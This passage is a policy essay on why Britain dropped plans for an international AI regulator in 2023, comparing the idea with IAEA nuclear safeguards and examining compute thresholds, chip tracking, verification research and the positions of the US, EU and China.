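| Rule-making | A "global regulator" in some reports | Guard rails, at first perhaps without legislation | Not among the summit's objectives | Dropped: no "rush to regulate" |
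| Inspection | Implied by the comparison with the IAEA | Access with the companies' agreement | Taskforce negotiating access | Voluntary access only |
| Testing | Possible task for a research centre or watchdog | Safety evaluation by government | Taskforce to become permanent | Survived, in national institutes |
| Scientific assessment | Possible task for a CERN-style centre | Safety research by the taskforce | "Shared understanding" of risks as an aim | Survived, as an international report |
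| Convening | A summit in the autumn | A meeting to exchange ideas | Talk of regular meetings | Survived, with two more summits planned |

The government kept the idea of testing models but dropped inspection. A tester examines the model that a company hands over, while an inspector can also check whether the company is hiding another one. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that the companies had made a non-binding agreement and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Britain wanted access to the models in the form the public would have, which Clifford considered enough for the tests it had in mind. It did not ask for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

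### What ministers and officials said afterwards

Bloomberg reported that Sunak, at his closing press conference on 2 November, said that before regulating the technology "we need to understand what these models are capable of". This is a fair reason to delay detailed rules but a weaker one for doing without an international watchdog, because inspecting and testing models is one way for governments to gain that understanding.

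Clifford gave evidence six days later, two days before his appointment ended, alongside Emran Mian, the senior technology official at Donelan's department. Greg Clark chaired the session. He and his colleagues did not directly ask either witness why the government had not pursued an international body, so the reasons have to be inferred from the witnesses' answers to other questions.

Speed was one of the government's arguments. An MP worried that a report by experts from 28 countries would be out of date at once. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would come after six months instead of twelve. He said Britain was taking part in the UN's new high-level body on AI but did not want to rely on it for the next summit because "these things traditionally take a long time". Donelan argued similarly against a domestic law. Legislation would have taken about a year, she said, and "we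 don't have a year to wait" because the next models would arrive within six months, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. A UK Parliament transcript records her later telling MPs that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two or three years, while Britain's institute could already evaluate models.

They were right that a treaty organisation could not have been ready for the models of 2024. That urgency explains why Britain began with national testing, but not why the agency disappeared from the agenda. The government could have started negotiating an agency while its own institute tested models, just as it started work on a scientific report that would take months.

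Clifford's account of the summit's second day gives a more lasting reason. Only like-minded governments joined the companies for the session on testing, which he called "less about a disagreement, and more a jurisdictional issue". He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He thought Chinese models were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime without broad cooperation on security, although the two sides' standards might move closer. Clifford said he was not an expert on China, but if he was right, an inspectorate covering all the leading developers was further away than even Sunak had suggested in July.

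His expectation that most countries would want their own capabilities also looks less certain after this hearing. He told the committee that the few companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China, and that the summit had left open what he crudely called the question of "AI takers and AI makers". A country with no frontier developer and few specialists may well want to test the models its citizens use, but it would find this hardest to do alone, so it would have gained the most from a shared agency.

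Clifford said that if someone had asked "in the summer" whether putting AI safety on the international agenda would be enough as the main outcome, "we probably would have" been happy with it. This suggests that the people planning the summit never expected it to produce an agency. But Clifford had joined the department only ten weeks earlier, and anyone looking back on a summit has an interest in remembering its aims as modest. His answer is better evidence of the government's hopes in late August than of what Downing Street was discussing in early June.

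Mian spent much of the hearing defending the absence of an AI Bill from the previous day's King's Speech. He said the government had not yet seen evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, though he called the judgment "really finely balanced". Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of those regulators needed even a small change. Neither man connected this to the London plan, but a government that saw no need for new AI legislation at home would have struggled to persuade others to accept a global regulator on its territory.

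South Korea, which was to co-host the next summit, raised the idea of an international body at Bletchley Park; Britain did not. On the first day South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The commentary also cites an unnamed policymaker, familiar with the various international talks, who expected no binding global rules on AI any time soon. In November 2025 *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described Britain's safety institute as a "novel institutional governance model" and one of the country's main contributions to the field.

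## What an IAEA for AI would have had to do

The British government never published a design for a global AI agency, so the best guide to what it would have needed is the IAEA itself. Governments negotiated the IAEA's parts at different times: a founding treaty, a bargain that made joining worthwhile, national declarations of nuclear material, rights of inspection, fixed quantities of material that trigger concern, a route to the UN Security Council, and a permanent staff. An AI agency would have needed some version of each. The fixed quantities would have been the hardest to reproduce, because AI has nothing quite like them.

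### Seventeen years to comprehensive inspections

The IAEA's Statute took effect less than four years after Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, but it allowed inspections only by consent, often for a single reactor or shipment. Comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The IAEA's Board approved the standard agreement for applying them in 1971, more than seventeen years after Eisenhower's speech.

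Even these safeguards had a serious gap, because inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

At the same pace, a proposal made in June 2023 would have produced a founding treaty in early 2027 and comprehensive inspections in 2040. Frightened governments might move faster. Still, the history supports Clifford's complaint that UN bodies take a long time, and it suggests that comprehensive inspections take longer to establish than the treaty.

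An AI treaty would also have had to define what it covered. The IAEA's Statute names the relevant materials, such as plutonium-239 and enriched uranium, and lets the Board add others. Plutonium-239 has a fixed physical definition, but the meaning of "frontier AI" changed with every major release. The agency's board would have had to keep revising the definition, and governments that joined would have accepted obligations they could not foresee.

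### A reason to join

Countries that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and the five recognised nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five accept much less inspection, because the IAEA checks only selected facilities there, under voluntary agreements.

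This part of the model would have suited AI badly. The companies able to train the largest AI models in 2023 were in the United States, London and China, as Clifford told MPs. The United States, Britain and China are among the countries that the IAEA inspects least, so an AI agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would have left those companies largely uninspected.

Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent for inspecting the leaders. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. New ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible. But the two sides inspected each other's bases themselves, without an international agency.

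It is also unclear what an AI agency could have offered everyone else. It might have provided chips, training or access to the best models. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to transfer chips or knowledge, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. But in 2023 anyone in most countries could use ChatGPT for free, so governments had less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for AI than they had in 1960 in exchange for a research reactor.

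### Declarations, inspections and referral

A state under comprehensive safeguards declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they can weigh, sample and count, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If the accounts show more material than the inspectors can find, the state has to explain the difference.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Inspectors use these amounts and deadlines to decide how accurately to measure and how often to visit.

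On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its regular budget has recently been a little over €400 million a year, with more than a third going to safeguards. The £100 million that Britain initially gave its taskforce was roughly a quarter of the agency's annual budget.

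Even with these resources, the agency gives its fullest assurance, called the "broader conclusion", about fewer than half of those states. It is a finding that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and that there is no sign of anything undeclared. The agency reached it for 75 states in its report on 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 states that had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

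An AI agency's inventory would presumably have listed advanced chips, their locations and the large training runs carried out on them. The training runs would have been harder to verify than the number of chips. Testing uranium shows whether it has been enriched, but examining a chip does not show whether it was used to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather. AI inspectors would therefore have needed records, which the operator could not fake, of the chips' past computations.

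Inspectors would also have needed access, and Iran shows that they can be denied it even when they have a binding agreement and know what they are looking for. After the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost access to the affected facilities. In February 2026 it stopped all its inspections in the country because of the renewed conflict, and by the Board's meeting in June it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power station, its director general said. The European Union complained in its statement that the agency could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

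When a state obstructs its inspectors, the IAEA can turn to the Security Council. Its June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), went to both the agency's Board and the Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers, can veto them. An AI agency could have reported a small country to the Council with some effect, but the United States or China could have vetoed action on a complaint about one of its own companies.

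An AI agency would also have had trouble hiring qualified staff. The IAEA can hire from a large civil nuclear industry and from national laboratories, but in 2023 most of the people who could assess a frontier model worked for the companies the agency would have inspected, often on salaries that no international organisation could match.

### Why chips suit an inspector

Altman had told the Senate that an IAEA for AI was workable because the supply chain for chips is narrow, and later research supports him. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. An agency with staff at these few sites could record every new AI chip and follow it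 to a data centre. In this respect chips are easier to control than plutonium, which forms in any reactor that runs on uranium.

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They divide an inspectorate's work into three tasks: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring all new chips go to known facilities, and finding hidden chips. They think current methods could handle the first two. Inspectors could watch a declared data centre with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results matched. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off.

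Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest belong to smaller known buyers, but roughly a million might be unaccounted for. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites.

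Satellite images can reveal large data centres because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. A site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws roughly 10 megawatts. An automated classifier found every site above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and an entire 100-chip facility fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit comes from this single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but someone who disguised a site might hide more than 10,000 chips.

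The search for hidden chips would have been easier for an agency that started in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agency that tracks every new chip has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The industry made most of today's 20 million chips after Sunak's trip to Washington, so each year of delay has added to the number inspectors would have to trace.

### A threshold that shrinks

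An inspectorate needs to know how many hidden chips would matter. AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's "significant quantity" is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 3.5×10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 116 days on 25,000 chips. Those chips would draw about 25 megawatts, and satellite analysts could probably find them.

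But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It models capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average estimate of *k* was 0.168. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

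Applied to the example, a sixfold annual improvement gives these figures:

| | Operations for the same capability | Days on 25,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 116 | 25,000 |
| One year later | 1.7×10²⁵ | 19 | 4,200 |
| Two years later | 2.8×10²⁴ | 3 | 700 |

After one year, the site needed to reproduce the original model is already too small for satellites to identify reliably. The table also assumes that chips do not improve, so it understates the difficulty inspectors would face.

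Sixfold is a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues could calculate *k* for only three families of models, all made by Meta, and the results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, 500 chips would be enough after twelve months. Their method also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. But inspectors would face the same problem even at threefold a year, because the number of chips needed would still fall from 25,000 to fewer than 3,000 in two years.

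If the significant quantity of plutonium fell at this rate, it would drop from 8 kilograms to 1.3 after a year and to about 220 grams after two. Critics have long argued that 8 kilograms is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6, but the amount needed for a bomb stays nearly constant because it depends on physics. The IAEA has therefore been able to build decades of measuring equipment and inspection schedules around the 8-kilogram figure.

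By December 2026 the AI threshold was missing even some leading models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report. McCandlish warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers.

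*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the website LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. That is a fair correction, but an agency that caught only the strongest models would still have missed some that had recently led the field.

Lowering the threshold would create other problems. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 2,500 chips for 116 days. A threshold at that level suits a national law, because the companies it covers are known and have to report their own training runs. An international inspectorate would have to find the developers who did not report, and it probably couldn't detect runs that small. It would also have far more models to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts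 that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

A threshold could instead move with the frontier, applying only to models within a certain distance of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That workload would be manageable, but the agency would stop monitoring models as powerful as those it had considered dangerous a few years earlier.

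Training compute has also become harder to define. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, initial training on large amounts of text accounted for 90 to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use computation to generate artificial training data, to have strong models teach weaker ones, and to train models to reason. Current rules often don't count this computation.

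For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat compute as a first filter. They propose that a large training run should trigger notification and closer examination, and that evaluations of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. That is sensible for a national regulator, but it leaves an inspectorate without a number that by itself shows a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten found no agreement on such a number among the eight treaty and verification proposals they compared. Four set a ceiling for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

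AI companies have started to look for other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a record of Anthropic's "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Loss describes the model itself, so developers cannot use better algorithms to get around a limit on loss, as they can with a limit on compute. But loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and could not do so by satellite.

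Chips still matter as the threshold shrinks, because running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies of it as researchers, takes a great deal of hardware. An agency might therefore be able to limit how widely companies used a dangerous model long after it could no longer stop someone from training one.

### What is ready and what nobody has built

An inspectorate set up in 2023 would have had very little equipment to start with. That March, shortly before the reports of the London plan, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had published a scheme, still only a design, in which chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could check them later.

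In more detailed work published in 2025, Harack and colleagues rated six kinds of AI agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. By their ratings, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which an IAEA for AI would have had to enforce, but could do so after five years. Rules on AI weapons would remain difficult to verify. One of the study's schemes for data centres would require purpose-built monitoring hardware and a separate data centre that both sides had vetted and trusted.

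These ratings are more robust than they may look, because the report deliberately uses worst-case assumptions that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that states will use AI for secret work. However, the ratings depend on "five years of serious effort", which is a demanding condition. If governments had begun in June 2023, they might have had a working system in 2028.

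*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose lead author is at the American research institute RAND, describes six separate ways of catching a violator. Three depend on people. States could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, or use their intelligence agencies. These need little preparation, and Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready". But their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

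The other three depend on technology: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of this. Until they make substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round it. Their scheme also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and the example in the table drops out of that range within two years.

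*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, June 2025) likewise concluded that the amount of monitored hardware would have to grow as chips and algorithms improved. These works have overlapping authors, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both that report and the RAND paper.

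Secrecy is an obstacle for inspectors even at declared sites. A company won't want a foreign inspector to copy its model, and a government won't want one to see how its intelligence services use their models. An article in Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution. The inspected party runs an agreed program on its private data and gives the inspector the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. The inspector learns only whether the rule was obeyed. Such methods exist, but nobody has used them to police the training of a frontier model.

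AI verification was still at the design stage in late 2026. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, described three broad ways for the US and China to check each other's promises in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They cautioned that these differed in maturity and needed more research and testing. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, wrote that it was building verification tools but needed companies and governments to decide which claims were most important to verify. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had earlier noted that current laws rely on developers to report on themselves, which does not remove the need for outside checks.

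### The obstacles that British officials mentioned

British officials mentioned very little of this in 2023. Clifford and Sunak spoke of national capabilities and legitimacy, the slowness of international bodies, the divide with China and the risk of legislating too early.

Analysts, by contrast, raised the problems of the shrinking threshold, the hidden data centres and the missing verification hardware. When Sunak spoke of licensing large training runs, he did not suggest that the measure would become less effective. His advisers may have understood these problems well, since Clifford knew the industry and the taskforce was recruiting technical experts. But no public statement shows that Britain gave up the idea because inspection would not work. Officials gave reasons of politics and time, most of which would apply even if inspection worked perfectly.

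### Other models proposed in 2023

Researchers had already begun to suggest institutions that would avoid some of these obstacles. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and several co-authors, described four. The closest to the IAEA is the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help countries apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance. An organisation that left out the monitoring could start without the missing hardware, but would have to trust its members to comply.

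The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change. It would need no inspectors, and its members would not have to give up secrets. The proposed AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on safety, so it resembles the CERN-style centre in the June 2023 reports. Harack and colleagues' later ratings favour this kind of body because states can already verify agreements to pool resources. The project would still depend on companies for access to their best models.

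The remaining proposal, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would spread access to advanced AI. This would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join, which an inspectorate alone would not. But it would also make powerful systems more widely available. Atoms for Peace had a similar problem, as it helped some countries acquire nuclear expertise that they later used for weapons.

That August, Robert Trager and colleagues moved further from the nuclear model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. A country would be certified if its laws and regulators met the international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

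Aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national authorities, but it does not license airlines and cannot ground them. Governments impose the penalties. If the United States decides that another country's aviation authority falls short of those standards, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to America. Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty and no inspectors in banks, but it reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of those with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of doing business in those countries.

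Certification would have avoided several of the obstacles. International staff would not need to enter a company's data centre or see its models, so secrecy would be less of a problem. National regulators could lower a compute threshold each year without amending a treaty. The bargain would also be clearer than in an inspectorate, because a country that joined would keep its access to markets and chips. Certification would also require countries to have some capabilities of their own, which addresses Clifford's point that most would want them.

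Audits of national regulators would not have found a hidden data centre, because a government that wanted to conceal a project could still maintain an excellent regulator for everyone else. The proposal by Trager and colleagues covered only civilian AI, so it left out military projects. There was also no agreed safety standard for frontier models in 2023 to certify anyone against, whereas governments had been writing aviation rules for decades.

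The certifying office could have been in London, and it would have needed far fewer staff than an inspectorate. Its decisions would have had force only if the largest markets and the countries that controlled the chip supply acted on them.

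## Why other governments were unlikely to accept a regulator in London

A regulator in London could have done little without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies were based and whose export controls governed the sale of advanced chips. It would also have needed the European Union for its rules to apply across the big Western markets, and China to cover every leading developer. In 2023 all three were making their own arrangements for AI, as were the United Nations and the G7. No published document shows Britain formally asking any of them to accept a London regulator, so there is no recorded refusal, but there is plenty of evidence of what each of them wanted instead.

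### Talks in Sweden

On 31 May 2023, three days before The Times reported the London plan, American and EU ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the two sides had set up in 2021 to ease trade disputes. Sam Altman took part in the talks, nine days after OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence. The ministers said afterwards that they would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI "within weeks", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said it would be open to "all like-minded countries", and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission hoped to bring in "our friends in Canada, in the UK, in Japan, in India". Britain was therefore one of several countries that might later sign a text drafted by the US and the EU.

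The United States and the European Union had started work that a London regulator might have done. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) announced three expert groups: one on AI terminology, one on standards and risk-management tools, and one on "monitoring and measuring existing and emerging AI risks". The groups had already issued a list of 65 key terms, with American and European interpretations and some shared definitions, and they planned a catalogue of risks. Sanchez-Graells, in a June article republished by Inforrm, thought it unclear what Britain would contribute to this work.

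Britain was absent because the council's only members were the United States and the European Union, which Britain had left. A glossary and a voluntary code fall far short of global regulation, and nothing agreed in Luleå would have prevented an agency elsewhere. But when Sunak reached Washington a week later to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI, the Americans were already cooperating on it with the EU, a much larger market than Britain.

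### American companies under American supervision

Darren Jones, the Labour MP who had asked in May whether a new AI organisation could be based in Britain, raised the main difficulty in July while chairing a hearing on the Atlantic Declaration, recorded in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK-US Atlantic Declaration* (2023). He asked whether there would really be "an agreement that the US will sign up to" if it might create international obligations affecting American industry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, called this "a really core question" but did not answer it.

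Over the next four months the American government built up its own supervision of those companies. In July the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their models rigorously, reduce harmful capabilities and protect the models from unauthorised release. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to seek information from frontier developers about their safety tests and cybersecurity. Two days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American AI safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has long written technical standards. The institute would help develop standards for safety and testing, and provide facilities for evaluating frontier models (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo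 at the AI Safety Summit 2023*).

By the time the summit opened, developers had made promises to the White House and faced requests for information from the Commerce Department, and they could expect a federal laboratory to test their models. A London regulator would have had to duplicate this work or persuade the Americans to share the results.

The United States also had no comparable regulator of its own. A week before the summit, Mark MacCarthy, an American specialist in technology regulation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the last three administrations had regulated AI through existing agencies, according to how people used it (*Large language models*, 2023). The consumer finance regulator dealt with lenders' algorithms, for example, and the equal employment commission dealt with hiring tools. Two senators had proposed a licensing system under an independent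 body, but MacCarthy saw no movement towards a single AI agency with regulatory power. Another witness, the consultant Paul Triolo, said there was some discussion in Washington of an agency for frontier models alone. Even so, Congress seems very unlikely to have given a foreign-based body powers over American companies that it had not given to any American one.

Altman had argued in May that control over the chip supply chain made an IAEA for AI workable, but that control was largely American. On 17 October the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and blacklisted two of the leading Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads. Triolo told the peers that Chinese AI companies were now more worried about getting chips than about regulation. The United States was using its control over chips to compete with China. To share that control with an international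 agency, it would have had to let the agency help decide who could buy chips, and nothing it did in 2023 suggests it was willing to.

### "We will compete as nations"

Bloomberg concluded from the summit that the United States was "reluctant to cede much of a leadership role" on AI to Britain. It quoted Raimondo telling delegates that countries had to find global solutions together but that "we will compete as nations". Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American AI policy away from the conference, so the speech could get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of their announcements insensitive.

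Officials from both countries denied any tension. The British official who said Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier added that the two sides had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and on its own policy announcements. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

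Raimondo's line also sounds harsher on its own than in context. In the prepared version of her speech, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she followed "Even as nations compete vigorously" with a call for global solutions. She used the nuclear comparison herself, recalling that superpowers had come together to create "global mechanisms of assurance", and said that AI would require global coordination. She also promised a formal partnership between the American and British institutes, and the two governments signed the agreement the following year.

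The denials are believable, and the promised partnership did follow. But neither official denied that the Americans had decided to have American models tested in America. That decision left little room for an international tester in London, even if the announcement was friendly to Sunak and agreed months ahead.

### The European Union's own law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and by autumn 2023 the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text. Bloomberg reported that the institutions expected the act to become law by the end of the year. It would be the first comprehensive AI law in any major market and would place heavier obligations on riskier systems.

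Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained to the Lords committee why EU rules tend to affect companies far beyond Europe. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. Making a separate version of a product for every set of rules is expensive, so many companies apply the European ones everywhere. Bradford calls this "the Brussels effect" and has written a book about it. She thought it would be especially strong for language models, because to avoid the EU's rules elsewhere a company would have to retrain its models without European data, and models improve with more data.

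That last step is doubtful, because a company could keep one model and release it in Europe later or with fewer features. But if the rest of Bradford's argument was right, the EU could influence the behaviour of AI companies worldwide through its own market, without negotiating a treaty or sharing control with anyone. A regulator in London could have offered the EU American and perhaps Chinese cooperation, but Britain could not deliver that. In return, the EU would have had to accept the authority of a body hosted by a country that had recently left the EU, partly in order to regulate differently.

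Bradford said the EU was also considering its own AI office to coordinate national regulators, and possibly EU-level supervision of the biggest companies. She thought this would help avoid the patchy enforcement that had weakened the EU's data-protection law. A global regulator in London would have overlapped with that office.

Britain had no comparable law to offer. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that even its preference for broad principles was not distinctive, since Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019. He doubted that other countries would hand Britain "the keys to global AI regulation".

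The delay before the EU's AI Act took effect was a case for a temporary arrangement or a testing team in London. It gave EU governments no reason to accept a permanent regulator that would still be there when their own law applied. Bradford expected about two years to pass between agreement on the Act and its application to companies, which she called "a lifetime" for generative AI. A London body that could act quickly might have been useful in the meantime, and Sunak's ministers emphasised Britain's speed.

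No EU official is on record as rejecting a London agency, so all of this is inferred from the EU's interests. The EU did not object to Britain hosting a meeting, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took part in the closing session at Bletchley Park.

### China: excluded, invited, present

An agency without China would have left out one of the world's leading AI powers, but it would have been hard to persuade the Conservative Party and the United States to accept one that included it. Britain never had to resolve this for an agency, but it faced the same problem on a smaller scale when deciding whom to invite to the summit.

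In June, Downing Street said the summit would bring together leaders from "like-minded countries", and China was likely to be left out, according to Today in the Markets' *Britain to host first global AI regulation summit in autumn*. Sunak spoke in similar terms to MPs on 4 July. A week later, at Darren Jones's hearing, the MP Ian Lavery assumed China would not attend and asked what would be lost as a result. Birtwistle answered that managing the most extreme risks would be much less effective unless everyone capable of building the systems followed the same rules. He had no settled view on whether the summit was the right place to seek that.

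Two other witnesses thought China's involvement would be difficult to arrange. Emily Jones, who teaches public policy at Oxford, recommended quiet technical talks, which would be less likely to upset the "US hawks" than a high-profile public meeting. Zeno Leoni of King's College London doubted that China would engage much further. He said China preferred to build its own international regimes where it could not impose its own standards.

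By September the government had invited China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that he did not think "we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said it was no use pretending that China would not be active in AI. News had just emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, and some Conservative MPs were attacking Sunak's whole policy of engagement with China. Dowden said the government was still "working through" exactly how China would participate.

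The Chinese government published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in mid-October. Triolo interpreted it as a way to set out China's position for the summit and to tell developing countries that China would represent their interests. He told the peers that the two sides lacked a shared vocabulary, with Chinese regulators working on "generative AI" and hardly anyone in China using the term "frontier AI", on which Britain had built its summit. He still thought agreement was possible. Chinese academics had told him that China could accept commitments like those the White House had obtained, provided they were presented as global best practice and not as American.

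China attended the summit at Bletchley Park, signed its joint declaration and shared a stage with representatives of the United States, Britain and the EU. It did not take part in the second day's session on testing, which was for like-minded governments. This worked for a conference because Sunak could hold one meeting with China and another without it.

An agency could not have been split as easily as the summit. Under the IAEA's rules, China has a vote in the General Conference, and Chinese citizens can work for the agency. A similar body for AI would have given Chinese officials some say over inspections of OpenAI and Google DeepMind while the United States was trying to keep advanced chips out of China. Inviting China to a two-day summit had already caused a row among Conservative MPs, and giving it permanent membership of an inspectorate in London would surely have caused a bigger one.

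Britain could have started with its allies and admitted China later. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, began as a G7 project and later admitted China. Governments had a strong reason to join it, because banks in every country want access to the dollar system. But Clifford's evidence that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets suggests China would have had less to gain from joining a Western AI agency. China's ambassador to the UN had also said in July that China opposed "exclusive clubs" in technology.

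### Rival venues at the UN and the G7

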